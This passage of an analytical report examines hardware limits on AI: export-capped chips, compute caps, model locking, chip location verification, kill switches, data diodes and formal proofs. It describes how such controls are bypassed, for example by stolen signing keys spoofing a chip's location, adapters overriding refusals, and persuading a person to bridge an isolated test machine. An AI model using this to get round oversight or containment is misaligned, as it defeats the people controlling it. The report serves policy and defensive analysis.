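Efficiency might grow more slowly under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains may come from more computation rather than a steady supply of new ideas. The computation used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a method that works better at larger scale would have looked like progress over time. If the paper is right, a cap on everyone would slow efficiency growth as well, and the 27-fold figure would be too high. A cap on only some developers would slow it less, because the others would keep scaling up and might publish what they learned.

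### A slower link between chips

Good engineers can work within a physical cap, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with export rules. Nvidia reduced the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The slower connection matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide the work among many chips, which must keep exchanging partial results.

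No software could make the link faster, so DeepSeek reduced the harm that the slower link did. Zhao and colleagues and the technical report describe four main measures:

- Each server of eight chips had eight fast network cards, which made up for some of the lost speed by carrying more traffic between servers.
- A schedule called DualPipe let the chips calculate on one batch of text while data for another was in transit. Without it, communication would have taken about as long as calculation.
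- Each token could use experts on at most four servers. Its data crossed the slower network once per server, and the chips inside then passed it on over NVLink.
- The chips sent much of the data as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

Pre-training took less than two months. The whole training run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it understates the cost of developing the model.

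Some of the handicap remained, because DeepSeek had to assign 20 of the 132 processors on each chip, about 15%, to communication. Taking 15% of the bill as a rough measure, this cost about $0.8 million. The restriction did not cause all of that cost, since an unrestricted chip would also have needed some of those processors for communication. The figure leaves out the programmers' time and the extra network cards.

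The faster connections that DeepSeek lacked would also help a model answer users faster. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens a second for one user if data travels over network cards like DeepSeek's, against about 1,200 on a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips at high speed. Nobody had tested the higher figure, and the cut to NVLink explains only part of the gap, because the newer system also connects many more chips directly.

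The number of chips was harder to work around. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". A year later, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company reported that its newer model trailed the leading closed models in world knowledge. It attributed this to using less computation in training, and planned to use more.

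The NVLink cap was physically secure but limited the wrong quantity, and DeepSeek recovered most of the lost benefit with software, without opening a chip. The work took scarce expertise, but DeepSeek then published much of the software, so other developers with the same chips could copy it.

### What joules measure and operations don't

The next argument is this report's own analysis, though it uses the measurements above.

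Limiting a robot's kinetic energy limits the harm it can do in a collision, because the body's tolerance for energy doesn't depend on the robot's program. Operations per second, by contrast, measure an input to a system, while harm depends on what the system produces and what people do with it. Nature doesn't fix how much a system can produce per operation, and developers work hard to increase it.

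Operations also accumulate over time. An arm that moves 10 kg at 0.25 m/s can deliver only 0.31 J in a collision, even after moving for a year. A chip that runs for a year does 8,760 times as many operations as it does in an hour, and someone who saves the results can build on all of them. A limit on operations per second therefore delays a large computation but doesn't prevent it.

Undoing a software limit sometimes takes very little computation. Restoring the filtered medical knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's largest DETER model took about 0.013 exaFLOPs, which an H100 can do in under a minute. A rule that applied only to large amounts of computation would not cover this.

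A larger model may not be better at a particular skill. Tan and colleagues conjecture that middle-sized models are best at spotting signs of an attack in code, network traffic and system logs, because larger ones tend to correct the anomaly that reveals the attack. Their evidence is thin. It includes only 12 current models, which differ in more than size, and a formula that they assume rather than derive.

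A low enough cap on model size would still be a real limit. A model with 10,000 eight-bit weights occupies 10 kilobytes, and no training method could fit the 100,000-word manual into it. But a model that small could not do much else either. Models become able to give dangerous help at some size between that and several billion weights. Nobody knows what that size is, and for skills it should fall as density rises. A Class I robot is also less useful than a strong one, but its designer can calculate in advance how much force is too much.

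Limiting a robot's energy does not prevent harm that has other causes, such as a weak arm mixing the wrong two liquids. Most harm from a language model also has causes other than energy.

### How many copies can run at once

The amount of computing power matters when harm depends on how much work a system does. Every running copy of a model needs memory and a share of a chip's time, and software can't create more chips.

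*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports the speed of one server with four older AMD accelerators, each with two processing dies. The server produced 89 tokens a second for one request, 1,042 for 32 simultaneous requests and 1,327 for 64. Doubling the requests from 32 to 64 raised the total by only 27%, so each user's answer slowed from about 33 tokens a second to about 21.

At 1,327 tokens a second, the server can write about 115 million tokens a day, enough for some 230,000 scam messages of 500 tokens each. Two such servers could write twice as many, and a criminal limited to those two could write more only with a more efficient model or better software. For this kind of misuse, a cap on chips works somewhat like a cap on energy, because the harm grows roughly in proportion to the quantity capped.

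The same applies to long attempts at a hard task. One hacking attempt with AISI's budget of 50 million tokens would occupy the whole server for between 80 minutes and ten and a half hours, depending on the share of tokens the model reads rather than writes. A thousand attempts would take months. Someone with a thousand servers could finish them within a day, which might matter a great deal to defenders trying to repair the flaw first.

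The limit set by computing power loosens as models become cheaper to run. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete DeepSeek-V3 runs at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that has a consumer graphics chip and costs about $10,000. This is possible because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. The server would be too slow for a large scam but fast enough for one patient person.

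The number of copies also matters less when a single success is enough. A scammer needs chips every day, but someone who wants a working exploit needs them only until one attempt succeeds, and can then share the exploit with people who have no chips.

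## Building a limit on AI into hardware

A cap on chips limits how much computing people can do, but not what they do with it. Several groups have proposed building more specific rules into hardware, so that a model runs only on certain chips, or a chip runs only in certain places or with a regulator's permission. How hard such a rule is to undo depends on what enforces it, which may be software even in a product sold as hardware.

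### A cap on mining that failed in three weeks

In early 2021 people were buying up Nvidia's gaming graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which means earning it by doing large numbers of calculations. That February Nvidia released a card, the RTX 3060, that detected mining and ran it at about half speed, though the chip could go faster. Nvidia said the cap was more than a setting in the driver, the program through which a computer controls the card, because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (software stored on the card) all checked one another.

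About three weeks later Nvidia accidentally undid the cap by publishing a test version of the driver that contained code meant for internal use. With that driver, some cards mined at full speed. Nvidia withdrew it, but people already had copies. Nvidia put a stronger cap on cards it shipped from May 2021, but a year later a mining company released software that fully removed the new cap on most of them.

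In both cases, owners only had to download a file, as with DJI's geofence, and didn't have to open the card. By contrast, DeepSeek never sped up the slow links on its H800 chips and had to design its training around them.

### Locking a model to certain chips

A developer might want to put a model on customers' devices without letting anyone run it elsewhere. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) tests two kinds of lock for this. A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong chip, and a hard lock makes it useless there.

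Their soft locks rely on the fact that chips differ in the shortcuts they support. One shortcut is pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero so that a chip with suitable circuits can skip them. The researchers fine-tuned models to make this sum as small as possible:

loss at the permitted setting + λ × (ε − loss at the forbidden setting)²

The first term is low when the model performs well in its intended use. The second is low when the model's error at the forbidden setting matches ε, a deliberately bad target. λ balances the two. One image classifier locked in this way got 93% of its answers right normally and about 10% after someone pruned a quarter of its weights, which is what guessing among its ten categories would score.

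The lock took about an hour on one chip to create and added no overhead when the model runs. But a device without the right circuits can imitate them in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights, which would do little to stop a thief. Someone with suitable data can also retrain the model to get around the lock. About five passes through the data recovered most of the accuracy of models locked against having half their weights pruned, although the lock in the example above held up better. One attempt to lock a model to a number format cut its accuracy from about 88% to 47% even on the permitted setting.

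A hard lock uses a physical property of the chip, called a fingerprint, as an encryption key. The developer encrypts the weights with it, and the device measures its own fingerprint to decrypt them when it loads the model. The strength of the lock depends on how many fingerprints are possible. One proposed fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or 1,048,576 possible values. Clifford and colleagues found that trying one value on a small image model took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the type of encryption, so trying them all would take 87 to 786 hours. At an assumed five cents an hour for a processor core, that is $4 to $39. Larger models would cost more to attack. The fingerprint is also the same for every card with the same chip design, so it can't distinguish an authorised card from an unauthorised one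 of that design.

A better fingerprint comes from the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in a chip's memory when it powers on, which differs from chip to chip. The fingerprint has more than 256 bits, so it has at least 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to guess the right one.

Even this lock protects only against someone who has the file but not the chip. An authorised chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who extracts the decrypted weights can run and share them like any other file. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods is secure on its own against a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access. The lock could help if someone stole the weights from a provider's storage, but would do little against a customer who has the device at home.

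Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help safety only in niche applications, at best. The method needs specialised, secure hardware that smaller developers may not be able to afford, and the variety of open-weight models and the devices that run them keeps changing. Clifford's example of a hospital diagnostic model locked to one MRI scanner suggests a suitable niche, because the hospital would gain little by moving the model to another machine.

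Casper's group also consider two ways to keep part of the process out of the user's hands. A developer could keep some of the network's layers on its own server, but every token then requires communication with that server, and attackers have easily reconstructed the hidden part of small models. The developer could instead use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, about a hundredth the size of the smaller language models discussed earlier.

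### Chips that report where they are

American export rules restrict which AI chips companies may send to China, but smugglers get around the rules. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others contain 10,000.

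Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described to Transformer how a server could check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away.

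Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia and the server checking its location is in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 750 km of the server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the chip can never appear nearer than it is. Ordinary networks are slower than light, so even a chip in the right place can appear too far away, and a regulator would need servers reasonably close to it.

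IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Nvidia has built a similar tool, which TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described as an optional software update that customers would install themselves. A smuggler could choose not to install it. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery.

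The US Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Senate version, as introduced, lets a "chip security mechanism" be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so a company could comply without changing the chip's circuits. *The Chip Security Act*, a commentary by the Foundation for American Innovation in favour of the bill, says that even on-site inspections could count.

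The industry has argued that the technology is unproven. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. It says the industry's demand for validation at global scale before any law takes effect is circular, because nobody will deploy the technology at that scale until the law requires it.

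The bill would also only provide a way to locate chips, not to switch them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

### When the owner is the attacker

Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that whatever signed it is nearby, but not that it was the right chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies the private key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracts the key can sign replies with it on another chip, so a chip in Malaysia could sign for one running in Shenzhen.

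Nvidia's location feature relies on confidential computing, a set of functions that encrypt data while a chip is using it and let the chip sign statements about what it is running. Companies developed this mainly so that cloud customers would not have to trust the cloud provider's software. Researchers have since shown that it gives little protection against someone who can touch the machine. In 2025 a team at KU Leuven in Belgium extracted sensitive information from highly protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Another team recovered signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and SC Media reported that these keys could also be used to breach Nvidia's protection for its AI chips. Neither Intel nor AMD intends to fix the problem, because they do not consider these functions meant to withstand physical attacks.

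That is defensible for a cloud service, where the provider has a reputation to protect and locks its buildings, but it doesn't suit export control, where the suspect is the person who has the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes the draft Chip Security Act for not specifying how anyone would verify a chip's location if its protected environment had been compromised.

Giving each chip a different key does not by itself contain the damage from a stolen key. Each processor with Intel's protected environment has its own key, but according to Keysight (2025), which sells electronic test equipment, someone checking a signed statement remotely can't tell whether it came from a stolen key, so one physical attack can undermine remote checks everywhere. Linking every key to a named chip in a register would limit the damage, because a stolen key could then impersonate only that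 chip. IAPS recommends such a register for location checks.

### Chips that need permission to work

Inspectors learn little about what a chip is doing from knowing where it is. At a uranium plant, they can measure how enriched the uranium is, but an AI data centre has no physical traces that distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. The paper describes two designs that build a restriction into the chip. With offline licensing, a chip needs a licence to operate. If licences expired, a smuggled chip would stop working without anyone having to find it or send it a signal. The "fixed set" design would limit which other chips a chip can connect to, so nobody could assemble a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

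A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, would check the AI chip's computation itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that could sign claims about what the chip does and enforce rules on it. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. Nobody could trigger this circuit remotely, which matters to an owner who fears that a foreign government might shut down a data centre.

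The rules would be firmware, so that governments could agree on new ones without replacing the chips. The hardware would stop the owner from changing the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also discusses changes to hardware, firmware and software, including parts retrofitted to existing chips.

The technology for building limits into AI hardware is unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that drew on 18 interviews with experts, concludes that people will probably be able to get around checks built into chips, or attached to them, until researchers make substantial progress. Both sides of a treaty would also need to know that the chip's supplier had not hidden a backdoor in it. One way to check is to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published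 design, but the paper lists that comparison among the unsolved problems. Devices outside the chip, such as power meters and taps on network cables, could be added to existing data centres, and both sides could inspect them more easily.

These proposals cover only large projects. Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that run thousands of chips for months, so the rules would not apply to someone using a single chip to teach a model knowledge that had been filtered out of its training data.

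They could also be abused. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a clause in the Senate bill that would make officials study ways to modify illegally acquired chips. It warns that attackers could use such a kill switch to disable chips in American hospitals and power stations. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece from the industry group ITI, raises privacy concerns about a later version of the bill that mentions checking workloads. Both groups have reasons to dislike regulation, but the first is right that a remote kill switch built for good reasons can also be misused. Baker's group suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

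### Chips with a model built in

A model's weights are normally stored in memory, where software can overwrite them. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, instead builds them into the chip's circuits. In February 2026 it announced a chip containing Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and said it could generate about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Taalas designed the chip for speed and low cost, not safety, but the design is closer to a mechanical stop than anything else here. No program can alter the built-in weights, and changing them means manufacturing a new chip. Taalas says it can adapt its design to a new model in about two months by changing only two layers of the circuit.

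But the company lets customers adjust how much text the model takes in and add LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights described in the previous section. Casper and colleagues list low-rank changes like these among the ways people have impaired a model's safeguards. So a downloaded adapter could still override a refusal built into the circuits without changing any of the original weights.

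A manufacturer could leave out the adapters and fix the processing of the input as well. The owner could then add only what fits in the prompt and a scaffold running on another computer. That would still allow documents and repeated attempts, and at 17,000 tokens a second the chip could use a budget of 50 million tokens in about 49 minutes. The manufacturer also could not retrain the built-in model to correct mistakes. If someone discovered a jailbreak, the manufacturer would have to add a filter or replace the chip.

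The fixed weights also restrict only the owner of that chip. Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight model, so anyone who dislikes the built-in version can download the weights and fine-tune them on a graphics card. A model that existed only in circuits would be harder to copy, but somebody must have had the weights as a file to make the chip.

### One-way links and separate machines

Developers who test whether a model can hack computers need to keep it from reaching real ones. Software isolation failed in several tests in 2026. Leaving out the connection to outside computers is a stronger barrier.

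A one-way link, or data diode, sends data through an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no program on either side can reverse the direction. Power plant operators use these links to send readings to an office network while blocking incoming commands. In a model's test environment, a link like this would let testers watch the model without letting outsiders change it through the link. Installing the link in the opposite direction would let testers load new data while preventing the weights from leaking out through it.

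Most network software relies on acknowledgements, which a one-way link can't return, so the sender can't learn that a message went missing and usually has to send data more than once. A chatbot is a worse fit, because people must send questions and receive answers, and two one-way links facing opposite ways form an ordinary connection. The design is therefore best suited to tests, stored weights and jobs that someone can load in advance.

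A computer with no network connection has the same limits, and people can carry data to and from it. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, probably got in on a removable drive. Someone in the room can undo a one-way link by plugging in a second cable, which is about as much work as bridging a safety switch. But an attacker on another continent can't do this, and neither can a model unless it persuades somebody to help.

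### What a proof can guarantee

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that testing and human-designed barriers would not reliably contain an AI system much more capable than its designers, because it might find a flaw they had missed. But even such a system could not prove a false theorem or break a law of physics. They proposed that developers write down exactly what a system must never do and attach a mathematical proof that it complies. An AI system could find the proof, which may be very hard, but a short program can check it. They also proposed hardware that would run code only if it came with a valid proof.

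The robot limits discussed earlier are a simple example of this argument. A light arm's mass and gears limit its kinetic energy, and this can be proved without considering its program.

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and so don't provide the guarantees people want about the physical world. Sorting a list can be fully defined in symbols, so a proof can show that a program does it correctly. To prove that a machine making DNA will never produce something dangerous, someone would first need a mathematical description of how human bodies respond to every possible sequence, and biologists have nothing close to that. Dickson also stresses that people would have to keep inspecting the actual machine to make sure it still matched the one in the proof.

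The location check shows how this can go wrong even when the mathematics is sound. The speed of light limits the distance to whatever signed the reply, but to conclude that the chip is there, we must also assume that the key never left it, which no law of physics guarantees. The proof for the robot arm is more reliable because it needs only a few facts that a technician can measure, such as the arm's mass and gear ratio. But it doesn't account for a spike on the end of the arm.

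Some of this disagreement is about how much to promise. In 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro joined a larger group to propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which any guarantee holds only relative to an explicit model of the world and may be probabilistic. Nora Ammann, another member of that group, answered critics in 2025, arguing partly that a guarantee can be useful without a perfect model of everything. That is a fair defence for narrow systems, but for a general assistant whose answers go to millions of people, Dickson's objection still seems stronger to me, since the harm happens in a part of the world the proof leaves out.

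### What raises the cost to undo

The mining cap was vulnerable because Nvidia could change it through an update. Removing every remote path would have prevented that accident, but it would also have stopped Nvidia from strengthening the cap on cards it had already sold. A manufacturer that can repair a limit remotely can also remove it. One compromise is to require two or more organisations to approve every firmware update, as Baker's group suggest for enforcement actions. This would have stopped a careless release if somebody at the second organisation had tested the driver.

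Suppose that extracting a key costs $5,000 (an invented figure) and a smuggler has 10,000 chips. If one stolen key can authenticate all of them, the attack costs $5,000, or 50 cents a chip. If every chip has its own key, and the regulator's server checks each one against a register, the attack costs $50 million. The regulator's record-keeping makes the same attack on the same hardware 10,000 times as expensive. Automating the extraction would shrink the difference, but somebody would still have to handle every chip.

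A tamper-evident seal is useful only if someone checks it and is willing to act. German factory managers often saw bypassed safety switches and left them alone. A chip that has to report regularly works better because missed reports can be noticed remotely, though they may only mean that the chip is broken or disconnected. Nvidia's plan to check customers' sites after delivery could help settle such cases if the inspectors are independent of the sales staff. According to CBS News, Nvidia's chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to the chief executive.

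How well a limit holds also depends on whether the owner wants to remove it. The hospital with the locked MRI model and the smuggler with a crate of chips both have all the time they need alone with the hardware, but only the smuggler has a reason to attack it. When the owner has such a reason, the controls are safest with somebody else. Expiring licences allow this without anyone having to guard the chips, because a chip becomes unusable unless its licence is renewed. But the licence issuer gains power over every data centre that depends on it, so other countries may prefer slower chips of their own. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, according to TRT World, and Nvidia denies it.
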